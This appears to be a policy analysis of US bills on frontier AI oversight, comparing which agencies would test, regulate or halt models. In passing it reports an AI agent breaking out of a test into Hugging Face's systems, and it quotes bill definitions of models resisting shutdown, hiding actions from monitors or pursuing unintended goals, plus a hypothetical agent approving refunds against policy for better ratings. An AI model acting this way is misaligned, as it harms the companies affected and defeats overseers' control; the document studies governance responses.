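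Private auditors would do most of the technical work, developers would pay for it, and the under secretary would mainly supervise, so the office could work with fewer people than a full testing agency. This is a better defense of the small office than its sponsors have offered. But supervision still takes expertise, because the under secretary would have to judge applicants' methods, review every incident report from a developer and advise the secretary on whether to halt a model. A weak reviewer might accept whatever the IVO or the company claimed.

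Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the limits on state laws and to the lack of an avenue for whistleblowers. On whistleblowers, *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay, points out that an employee could use the confidential incident channel, which is open to the public, but could then lose their job. The June draft would have protected such employees. Restoring that protection would have little downside and would help an understaffed office learn about problems that a company preferred not to report.

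### The Hugging Face breach and Subramanyam's amendment

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Obernolte and Trahan had been working on the bill since the June draft, so it was not a response to the breach, but the breach gave them a vivid example. LawAI reports that the earlier announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led Trahan to support the June draft. The day the sponsors introduced the bill, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill that would give the Homeland Security Department a shutdown power.

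Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in Obernolte's announcement that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach as a loss of control, even though it began in a test, because the exception for tests covers only deception. But the report would have been confidential, available to participating state attorneys general but not to the public. The public would have seen only a yearly summary, starting in 2028, that combined incidents and did not name developers.

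It is less certain that the secretary could have halted the model. The bill's list includes a cyberattack without human oversight and evading a developer's control, but the secretary would have needed evidence that the same model might foreseeably contribute to a disaster affecting more than 50 people or costing over $1 billion. A single break-in at a technology company might not have been enough.

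In August, Subramanyam asked for language in the bill on containment, meaning measures to keep a model from escaping the systems where its developer runs it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee markup in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

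The amendment would fill a gap. The July text requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, which mainly addresses theft. It does not expressly require them to keep an agent inside its test environment. The under secretary might add this requirement to the minimum rules for risk plans, but a company could object that Congress had given the office only narrow powers. A clear duty in the statute would avoid that objection and leave the under secretary one less rule to write in 180 days.

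### Trahan's revision and the state laws

Section 9 would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft, which would have barred any state law aimed at the development of AI models. But it has no expiry date, while the June draft's limits would have expired after three years.

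Trahan's office said the section was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Those states could reasonably argue that a law enacted before the bill passes does not impose "new" obligations. The section also protects developers of any AI model, whereas the bill's federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not make the developer of a small, specialized biology model pay for an outside audit of catastrophic risks, even though that developer would face no federal audit.

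The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* also raises the possibility that the federal rules might not survive a court challenge. The bill has no provision to restore the state laws if that happens.

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would set a federal minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep stricter laws. Trahan had not released the text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

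Neither account mentions new funding, staff or a firmer legal basis for the under secretary's office. If the full text doesn't add them, the revision will make the office's problem worse by giving it more incident reports to review and a new subject to regulate. A federal floor would reduce the harm from a slow start, though, because stricter state rules could continue while the federal ones were delayed.

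Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. A state law that gave developers 48 hours to report an incident would clearly be stricter than the federal 72-hour deadline, but one that allowed 15 days and covered more kinds of incident would be harder to classify. The under secretary could make these decisions, but the office would then need lawyers as well as engineers. Leaving them to the courts might mean developers waited years to learn which rules applied.

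The industry does not want to wait. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach." CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the three areas in this bill.

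Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that another panelist, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year block on state laws, which was in the June draft but is not in H.R. 9925. Fiefia said states should keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud while Washington handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Yet he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The July version of section 9 would probably block both requirements. Trahan's floor would let Utah keep them if they were stricter than the federal rules.

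## Proposals that give the work to other departments

The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce responsible for the rules, the auditors and any order to stop a model. Three other bills would give parts of this work to other departments. The American AI Security Act would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA test the models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to shut down a system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test frontier models. The White House has also set up a task force and signed an accord with AI companies, neither of which needed a new law.

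| Bill | Who writes the rules | Who tests models | Who can stop a model | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (2026) | Commerce, with the Defense Department, the NSA and others | NSA | The NSA, in effect, because developers must generally follow its recommendations before release | Writes the regulations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Homeland Security | Nobody | Homeland Security, after an incident | Gives advice on orders |
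| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Congress, on Energy's advice | Energy | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the program | None |

### The NSA as tester

Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act in September 2026 and introduced it with Mike Lawler on November 10. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The developer would have to do the same before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

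New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that each review would take up to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without them.

This default protects companies from an agency that stalls. But an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline, and a developer might gain from submitting several models at once. If the 30 days began when a developer announced its plans, rather than when the NSA had full access to the model, a slow handover would use up the time for testing.

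Frequent updates would add to the work. A company that substantially modified its model every two months would spend about half the year waiting for reviews, or nearly all of it if the NSA always took the extension. Customers could keep using the older version during each review, so the delay would hurt the company less than a ban would.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter most for weapons-related tests, because a tester who cannot see classified research may be unable to tell whether a model's answer would help or mislead a weapons program. They matter less for testing whether an agent deceives its operators, which private organizations may do better. The government could also give some private testers clearances, as it does for defense contractors. His argument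 is therefore strong for part of the work. It conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors for nearly all of it.

Gottheimer also doubts that companies will keep cooperating. On the day of President Trump's June order, he said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He acknowledged that "good actors" worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he worries that other developers might not.

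Gottheimer may have chosen the NSA partly because he is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees it. The NSA also had a classified role in testing under the June order, so the bill would build on work it already does. But besides defending American computer systems, the NSA breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws could help it break in. American developers might struggle to convince foreign customers that the NSA had used its access only for safety tests.

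The reviews would come before release, so they would probably not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. They also focus on what a model could help someone do, so the NSA might measure an agent's hacking skill without learning whether the agent would hack a company without being told to.

Gottheimer's other plans would leave some of the work with NIST. His Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for organizations that use AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

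### A shutdown power at Homeland Security

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23, 2026. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated July 13 that Lieu posted, gives the details. Its main figures match those Broadband Breakfast reports for the introduced bill.

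The bill uses money to decide which systems it covers:

- Training the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company must offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Both tests have problems. Cloud prices tend to fall, and a training run that costs $120 million today would cost $90 million after a 25 percent price cut. The resulting system would no longer be covered if the department used current prices. The revenue test is worse, because a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so a literal reading would exempt even the largest company's newest model until 2028. The secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could fix both problems without going back to Congress.

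A covered company would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which would write the rules. CISA would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or switch customers to an earlier version before shutting the system off. It would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, since a hospital or power company might depend on the system.

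The binding rules would be due 90 days after enactment, but CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut down a system. Companies might therefore have to meet the requirement three months before they got the advice. The draft also authorizes no money for this work. Senate appropriators want to give CISA about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly 268 times CAISI's yearly appropriation, but CISA needs that money for other duties, such as helping to defend government networks, water systems and hospitals.

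### When Homeland Security could act

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," which makes it sound more preventive than it is. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act before an incident, on evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk.

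An incident can be less than a catastrophe. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes a system that resists a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. If a customer service agent started approving refunds against company policy to get better ratings, the company might have to report it to Homeland Security within 15 days. The secretary could then order only "proportionate" action, which should rule out shutting down the whole model in a case like this.

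The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

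A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the secretary of commerce to renew a final order every 90 days based on current facts. A company under a Homeland Security order might therefore have to win in court or persuade the department to lift the order.

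The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Ignoring an emergency order for 45 days could cost a company $900 million, twice the maximum for a single continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. The draft creates no criminal penalties, and it lets companies correct minor violations within 30 days without punishment.

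The Hugging Face breach shows a large gap in the bill. The bill counts incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the breach began during a test. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exception ended when the agent left that environment. The requirement that the company offer the system to others would be harder to get around, because OpenAI had not released the model. The FRONTIER Act's orders could cover internal use.

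Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce issued export controls in June that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic. Export law is poorly suited to a model that is dangerous inside the United States, but the episode weakens the argument that Commerce should have only an advisory role because it has no experience of blocking access to a model.

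Moran has also sponsored an AI Incident Reporting Act that would require reports to Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If Congress passed all three bills unchanged, a developer might have to report the same loss of control to the FRONTIER Act's under secretary within 72 hours, to the secretary of commerce within seven days and to Homeland Security within 15 days. Combining the deadlines would be easier than deciding which department should lead the response.

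Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee late that month. If it lapses, both sponsors will be well placed to try again. Lieu will be Democratic caucus chair, and Moran will be a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The AI caucus plans to help Congress respond quickly to AI failures by drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community, according to Lau and colleagues.

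### Mandatory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part.

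On request, the developer would have to hand over whatever the program needed, which might include the system's code, training data and weights. This is much more access than CAISI has. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill's duties would begin when a developer took steps to start training, so they could apply to a model it never released.

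Besides testing for risks from weapons and cyberattacks, the department would collect data on how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure, or significantly erode civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. It would run classified tests with expert attackers, arrange outside assessments where feasible, and give each participant a report on the risks it found. Nobody has a standard test for whether a model will erode labor markets, so assessing that risk would be closer to economic research than to red-teaming.

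Under the bill, a developer that takes part in the program and supplies what the department requests can release its model even if the model fails every test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals," but the bill does not require approval. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test. The department might argue that a developer had not fully taken part until the tests were over, and could then delay a release for months without finding the model unsafe.

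Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this "a de facto regulatory scheme" and expects it to become an active one, which the sponsors seem to want. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary of energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, including standards, licensing requirements and any new agency it might need. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the options would include "potential nationalization." The program could open as late as 90 days after enactment, which would leave 270 days to gather evidence for the first recommendations. The bill provides no new funding, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

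The sponsors wanted to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Those concerns are not specific to the Energy Department, and the bill does not explain the choice. Biometric Update suggests the department was chosen because it runs some of the world's most powerful computers and has long done national security research. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an earlier bill on Joe Manchin's Senate website, makes a similar case, noting that the 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that the program for maintaining the nuclear arsenal has classified computing.

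These advantages apply mainly to weapons and to tests that need a lot of computing power. The laboratories have less obvious expertise in civil liberties or employment. Biometric Update also expects civil liberties advocates and industry to question why an energy agency should do this work when Congress could create an independent commission. It also points out that yearly updates to Congress would not replace a standing system for reporting incidents after release.

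### Proposals for a new agency

Some members of Congress want an agency outside the existing departments. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Crowell & Moring report that it would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI risks. Abdul El-Sayed, who was elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, has proposed both a ban and an independent AI safety agency.

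Delays at the FRONTIER Act's office would postpone developers' duties, but under the Sanders and Casar bill, development would stay paused until the agency existed. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the agency set up and funded quickly, but an even stronger reason to fight the bill.

### The White House task force and the companies' accord

The executive branch has also moved some of its AI coordination away from Commerce. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, which earlier reports called the "Super Intelligence Force." The task force can bring agencies together, but only Congress can give them new powers over companies.

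CAISI's place in the task force is unclear. On October 13, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios of the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they asked the administration to make sure CAISI had enough money and technical expertise. They wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks, with private testers supplementing that work. Their request, which the administration has no duty to follow, would spread the testing across departments without moving NIST's standards work.

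The voluntary accord that Trump and several AI companies signed on September 29 leaves the companies in charge of their own internal and external reviews. No agency can use it to force a review or stop a model. If a company misled its customers about a review, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act under existing consumer protection law. It is unclear whether CAISI would have any part in the external reviews.

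Some companies have promised outsiders more access than either the accord or the NSA bill would require. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," and said his company would provide desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice problems during training and internal use, months before the NSA saw the model. But they would work there at the company's invitation and could not order it to stop.

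## What a statute would change compared with the voluntary arrangement

CAISI cannot order a company to hold back a model, and neither can an outside evaluator whom the company invites into its offices. Congress could create that power, but H.R. 9363, the bill that has advanced furthest, would not. It would give CAISI a legal basis, a budget figure and some hiring authority, but leave its work voluntary. S. 5616 and H.R. 9925 would put duties on companies, though they differ greatly in the powers they would give the officials in charge.

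### Four designs side by side

| | CAISI today | H.R. 9363 (2026) | S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | H.R. 9925 (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NIST's general authority and the secretary's decision | Statute establishing a center at NIST | Statute establishing a separate Commerce office | Statute giving duties to an under secretary, with no section establishing an office |
| Who appoints the head | Secretary of commerce | Secretary, through the head of NIST | President, with Senate confirmation | Secretary |
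| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Developer runs the test; office can demand "materials" | Private auditor gets access; under secretary can see its full report and supporting materials |
| Power to delay or stop a release | None | None | Under secretary can ban a release after a review | Secretary can halt a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days |
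| Penalties | None | None | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a banned model | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order |
| Money authorized in total | None by name; Congress appropriates $10 million a year | $120 million over six fiscal years | $50 million, with no period given | None |
| Special hiring power | None of its own | 15 experts | 50 posts | None |
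| Expiry date | None | Five years after enactment | None | None |

S. 5616 is the only proposal that combines compulsory duties with funding and special hiring authority. The office backed by the heaviest penalties would have no authorized funding, and the office with $120 million could not penalize anyone.

H.R. 9363 is meant to make the center permanent, but it is the only design in the table with an expiry date (last row).

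### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months. It has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it on June 1. On May 1, its own testers find that the model, with its ordinary safeguards on, gives serious help with making a biological weapon, including steps that can't be found in public sources. Assume that whichever bill applies has been law long enough for its rules to be ready. The example leaves out state laws, which might require the company to disclose some of what it found.

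Under the present arrangement, the company largely decides whether the federal government learns of the danger. If it has already given CAISI access to the model, the center's testers might discover the danger. They could suggest better safeguards and probably alert other agencies. If the company has no agreement with CAISI, the center might learn of the danger only by testing the model as a customer after June 1. Either way, the company could release the model on schedule. The center could warn the public only with its superiors' permission, and in June 2026 they told it to pause its public reports.

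H.R. 9363 would change little before June 1. The center would still need the company's agreement to test the model early. Its director could send an assessment directly to the National Security Council, and a call from the White House might persuade the company to wait. But the director could not publish the company's own test results without the company's consent, and no government could use those results to regulate the activity they concerned.

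Congress might eventually hear of the problem through a yearly report on the center, which would have to cover new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The House Science Committee's text makes the report due 90 days after the president submits a budget. Presidents are supposed to do that in early February, which would make the report due in early May, so a discovery later that month might not reach Congress for a year.

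S. 5616 would make the company run the office's evaluation, send in the results and give written notice before releasing the model. The office would learn of the danger when the company filed, so a company that postponed its release could probably keep the result to itself until then. If the office accepted the notice on May 1, the under secretary would have until July 30 to finish a review and until August 4 to announce a ban. With a finding this serious, the under secretary would probably act much sooner.

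The company might still release the model on June 1 if the review was unfinished, because the bill does not expressly require it to wait. A later ban would probably force it to cut off its customers, since the bill counts providing access as deployment.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the secretary of commerce the clearest power to stop the release, but the secretary might not learn of the danger in time. The company would be in the bill's highest tier and would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but a dangerous answer in its own test would not count as one. It would also have to publish the results of its risk assessment, but could wait until the day it released the model.

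The company's licensed auditor, or IVO, would probably be the first outsider to know. The company would have to show the IVO its test records only "upon request." If the IVO asked for them and concluded on May 6 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary by May 9. If the finding also overturned an earlier favorable assessment, the IVO would have to send the under secretary and the company a supplemental report by May 13. State attorneys general who had opted in could receive both the referral and the report. If the report arrived on May 13, the company would have to respond formally to the under secretary by June 3, two days after the planned release.

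The secretary could act without waiting for that response. After giving the company notice and a chance to fix the model, the secretary could issue a provisional order on May 15 blocking the release until as late as June 29. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. For example, it might allow the release once the model reliably refused a defined set of requests about pathogens. The company could apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

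However, if the IVO decided that the model's benefits outweighed its risks, it would have no duty to refer the matter to the secretary. The under secretary might then not see the finding until the company released the model or the IVO sent its next regular report, which could be almost six months away. A simple amendment would fix this by requiring developers to report a dangerous test result within 72 hours, as they must for a theft.

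The attorney general might also be able to stop the release. H.R. 9925 would require a large developer to follow its own published risk plan, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce that duty. If this company's plan ruled out releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon, a judge could order it to comply. Companies would therefore have a reason to promise as little as the under secretary's minimum rules allow.

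### What any statute could add, and what takes regulation

In the example, codifying the center would do almost nothing to stop the dangerous model. It would mainly benefit the center itself, first by protecting it from abolition while the statute was in force.

A statute can also strengthen the center's claim to money. If H.R. 9363 became law, the center's supporters could point to the $20 million a year that both chambers had approved, although appropriators could still refuse to provide it. Representative Lieu's H.R. 8516 is more explicit that funding is not guaranteed. According to Bill Sponsor, it would have NIST's director establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations." Without the money, NIST might not have to establish the center.

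Hiring is probably the most practical gain. H.R. 9363 would give the center 15 special posts that it would not have to share with the rest of NIST, and the center needs them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mentions that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the institute in 2024, left around the same time as its director, Chris Fall. Special pay would help the center replace people like Christiano, though it would not protect staff from political pressure.

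Congress can also offer companies legal protections that the secretary cannot, such as H.R. 9363's limits on disclosing their information or using it to regulate them. These protections might persuade developers who now hesitate to share their models with the center, so even a voluntary statute could increase access somewhat.

None of these benefits comes automatically with a statute, as H.R. 9925's lack of money and hiring power shows.

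Compulsory access, binding deadlines, fines and orders to stop a release all need a statute that regulates companies. H.R. 9363 would not grant these powers. The version Obernolte introduced, which the House printed in June, would have given no new enforcement authority to the director, the secretary or the head of NIST. The committee's text expressly withholds such authority only from the director, but it gives none to the secretary or the head of NIST either.

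The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A center under H.R. 9363 could run comparable tests on AI models, and its director could choose to publish the results, but it could not set a standard that every model had to meet.

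S. 5616 and H.R. 9925 would regulate developers, and H.R. 9363 would make CAISI permanent by codifying it, but none of the three bills would do both. A member of Congress who wants reliable testing backed by the power to act on the results would need to support both kinds of bill, or one that combines them, as the Great American AI Act draft partly did.

### The argument from permanence

Obernolte's main argument for codifying the center is continuity. At a House hearing in early 2026, he said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency," MeriTalk reported. He wanted a body with a "long-term mission," as the bipartisan House AI task force had recommended in the previous Congress. He also thought its evaluations would help agencies that regulate particular industries, such as medicine or aviation. Those agencies could rely on the center's tests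 more easily if it was likely to still exist in five years.

The center's history only partly supports this argument. It survived the change from Biden to Trump without a statute, and Obernolte himself said it had kept "many of the same functions." But the administration damaged it by including its staff in mass firings, renegotiating its agreements with companies, renaming it twice and going through two directors in four months. H.R. 9363 would have prevented the renamings, because it fixes the center's name in law, but none of the other damage. The firings of early 2025 also hit many agencies with a firm legal basis.

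A codified center could also have a narrower mission than Obernolte wants. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, supported codifying CAISI but said it should focus on "what NIST is really good at," meaning standards. H.R. 9363 would allow a director who agreed with Kratsios to put nearly all the center's staff on standards.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows that a statute may do little to protect an office whose leaders oppose its work. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to police banks and lenders, and gave it stronger legal protection than any of these bills would give an AI office. The Senate confirms its director for a five-year term, and its money comes from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly appropriations. However, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, the president can dismiss the director at will.

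Even so, the bureau has lost money, leadership and direction while remaining a statutory agency. In January 2018, its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money from the Federal Reserve that quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. In February 2025, another acting director, Russell Vought, declined the Federal Reserve's next payment and told the staff to stop nearly all their work. Each man was also running the White House budget office at the time. In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

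But the bureau's statute did help slow its dismantling. A union representing its employees sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge ordered the administration to stop dismantling the bureau while the case continued. The case was still before the appeals court at the end of that year. CAISI's staff would have a much weaker case if the secretary closed the center, because no law requires it to exist. A statute therefore makes abolition slower and more public, which may be enough to keep an office open until an election.

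An AI office that relied on yearly appropriations would be easier to defund than the CFPB. A 1972 statute created the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific subjects. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed that September, though Congress has never repealed the statute. The National AI Advisory Committee is a closer parallel to CAISI because its legal basis is the 2020 act that H.R. 9363 would amend. The committee's public meetings had lapsed by early 2026.

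The top post could be left vacant just as easily under a statute. H.R. 9363 gives the secretary three months to appoint the center's first director but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. CAISI has had only an acting head since July (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the same could happen under H.R. 9363. The risk of a long vacancy would be even greater under S. 5616, because each new under secretary would need a nomination and a Senate vote.

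An administration that disliked any of these laws could weaken it considerably by doing nothing, though the effects would depend on the office's powers. If H.R. 9363's center had no money or leader, it would run fewer tests, and companies could carry on as before. Under S. 5616 or H.R. 9925, neglect would also weaken the law's checks on companies, because there might be nobody to review their notices or license their auditors.

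The president could also leave a codified center intact but give its most important work to someone else. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the force's announced leaders comes from Commerce. Because H.R. 9363 would guarantee the center a place in White House talks on AI policy, the center's director would probably get a seat on the force, but the other members could ignore the center's advice.

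Obernolte's bill would be more useful if it also addressed these weaknesses. Congress could require the center to test a minimum number of models a year and publish at least a summary of each result. It could also set a deadline for filling a vacancy and bar the secretary from firing a director over an unwelcome finding, though courts might not uphold that ban. H.R. 9363's yearly report to Congress comes closest to such a safeguard. It would cover the center's budget, goals, measures of success and staffing gaps, so members would at least see a decline in time to act.

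## The arguments for and against placing the work in Commerce or NIST

Most of the bills would put AI oversight somewhere in the Commerce Department, but their sponsors have said little about why. The department has two separate qualifications. NIST knows how to measure what a model can do, and companies give it access to unreleased models partly because it can't punish the companies. The secretary and the Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a company from selling its product. Secretary Lutnick used that power against Anthropic in June 2026, and the episode is relevant to nearly every argument about where the work belongs.

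### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with filters that sent risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. On June 12, Lutnick wrote to the company that no foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license from Commerce. Export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, presumably because it could not quickly check every customer's nationality.

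The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic said officials had offered only "verbal evidence" that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could find the same minor flaws, as The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the restrictions on how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. Miller (2026),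 in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on June 30 that Commerce had reviewed those concerns and lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

Outsiders cannot tell which side was right. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that "we have no neutral way to settle it." CAISI is the obvious candidate to settle it, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center had only a marginal part in the decision. Commerce formally made the decision, but according to Transformer it came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president.

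### Trust in a tester that cannot punish

The first argument for NIST is that companies are willing to cooperate with it. A developer has less to fear from handing over a model without its safeguards if the tester cannot fine it or delay the release. The record supports this, since five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI and developers have frequently supplied such versions. A May 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner called the center an "early alert system" and argued that a more confrontational approach would have been disastrous. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the center's pre-release tests among the existing building blocks of a federal system. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a tester that cannot stop its products, but the access it has given is still valuable.

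The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the president's voluntary review system can miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the reviews are too short. The center's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar gap because they did not include every frontier developer. They also did not provide for public reporting. A company has the most reason to withhold a model from review when it expects an embarrassing result, so voluntary review is likely to fail in the cases that matter most.

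The June order also complicates the argument from trust. NIST cannot punish anyone, but its director answers to a secretary who can. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model is already dealing with a department that could use export law to block the model. Anthropic sent technical staff to meet Commerce officials the Monday after the order, because that was the quickest way to get its models back on the market. Companies will evidently cooperate with a department that can punish them, but they may show it mainly what helps their case, and a tester also needs to hear about failures that nobody else has noticed.

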